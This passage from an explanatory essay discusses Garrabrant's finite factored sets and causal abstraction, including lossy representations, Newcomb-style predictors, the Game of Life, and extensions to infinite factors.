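Garrabrant calls a description "lossy" if it omits information. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) use a stricter test that depends on whether the missing information has any effect. They study the abstract invariance condition, which forbids grouping two detailed values together if they have different effects. Total cholesterol breaks this condition because it adds together one type of cholesterol that raises the rate of heart disease and another that lowers it.

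With an opaque box, a one-bit prediction satisfies the condition because all the program traces that end in one-boxing, which it groups together, lead to the same contents and payoff. The prediction omits nearly everything about the trace but isn't lossy in this sense. Wentworth's independence test, described earlier, can give a different result because it also counts correlations that don't affect the payoff.

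With transparent boxes and Drescher's rule, the prediction does break the condition. A forecast of two-boxing groups two-boxers, who get $1,000, with rebels, who get nothing. The actual choice breaks it too, since "one box" covers both rebels and one-boxers. Grouping one-boxers with conformists is harmless if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor sometimes errs, this grouping also loses information, because their expected payoffs differ slightly.

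Xia and Bareinboim also show how to keep using a lossy description. In their main example, an insurer offers a good cheap plan, which pays 90% of claims, and a bad cheap plan, which pays 10%. Someone who records only that a plan is "cheap" can't say what effect it has. Xia and Bareinboim put the missing detail into an unobserved variable and give each detailed value the probability it would have had in that situation. If a company sells the good plan to four-fifths of its cheap-plan customers, a claim on a cheap plan there has a 74% chance of being paid. At another company, which sells the good plan to one-fifth, the chance is 26%.

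If we do the same for a forecast of two-boxing, the unobserved variable is how the agent responds to an empty box. If two-boxers and rebels are equally common, the average payoff under this forecast is $500. That average would help someone predict the predictor's costs, but neither kind of agent receives $500.

### Computation and the two reasons for loss

Finite factored sets don't fully capture defiance or lack of room, Garrabrant's two reasons why a prediction that an agent can inspect has to be lossy.

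If an agent reads a forecast and always does the opposite, the forecast and the choice each determine the other. They divide the possible worlds in the same way, so as partitions they are the same variable. The same is true if the agent always does as predicted. The theory represents the information in a forecast but not its meaning, so it can't distinguish a forecast that is always right from one that is always wrong. Defiance does appear indirectly when we require the forecast to be correct, as with the missing rebel in the box that tracks the actual choice. There, a combination of responses has no corresponding world, so the responses can't be factors.

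The lack of room is harder to represent, because the theory has no measure of size or time. Garrabrant's slides include an example with a real computation, the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, the history of a cell after t steps contains every starting cell within t rows and t columns, which is 49 cells after three steps. The theory's order therefore follows how influence spreads through the computation, and a coarse fact about part of the board can come strictly before the full run.

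The starting board determines the full run, and the full run includes the starting board, so they are the same partition, even though the full run takes far longer to write down. The same is true of the source code and trace of a program with fixed inputs. The earlier step-counting argument relied on a difference between source code and trace that a finite factored set doesn't represent.

Knowing the program and its inputs creates a further difficulty. A deterministic program has only one possible run on given inputs, so there is only one world, and every variable has an empty history. Putting the prediction before the choice requires worlds in which the program's output is different, even if those worlds are mathematically impossible. An agent that hasn't finished calculating might assign probabilities to these worlds, as a logical inductor does. Garrabrant hopes to infer an order among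 mathematical facts from such probabilities, but says the theory is "still far from ready" for this.

He also warns that his applications to agents are much more speculative than the mathematics, and that some will probably be dead ends. One of these applications tries to remove the circularity in an agent's planning by placing the agent's coarse model of the effects before the decision and the actual effects after it. The result about coarser variables guarantees only that the model is no later than the effects. Where the decision falls relative to them depends on the factors.

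The 2021 theory covers only finite sets of worlds, partly because histories may not exist in infinite sets. For example, we can determine whether an endless sequence of bits contains finitely many 1s while ignoring the first ten bits, or the first million. No particular bit is necessary, so there is no smallest set of bits that answers the question. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends histories and the main theorem to infinite collections of factors by working relative to a chosen probability distribution and ignoring differences that have probability zero. This could allow for programs with unlimited running time, but it doesn't account for the computing resources each step uses.

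Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that their version of the theory may help explain systems that refer to themselves, such as language models that can describe their own thinking, where a summary of a thought may influence later thoughts. An agent that reads a forecast of itself has the same structure, because the process includes a coarse description of itself. Finite factored sets can place that description before the finished process. To show how much detail the description could contain, the theory would also need to include a count of the steps the agent takes to read it.
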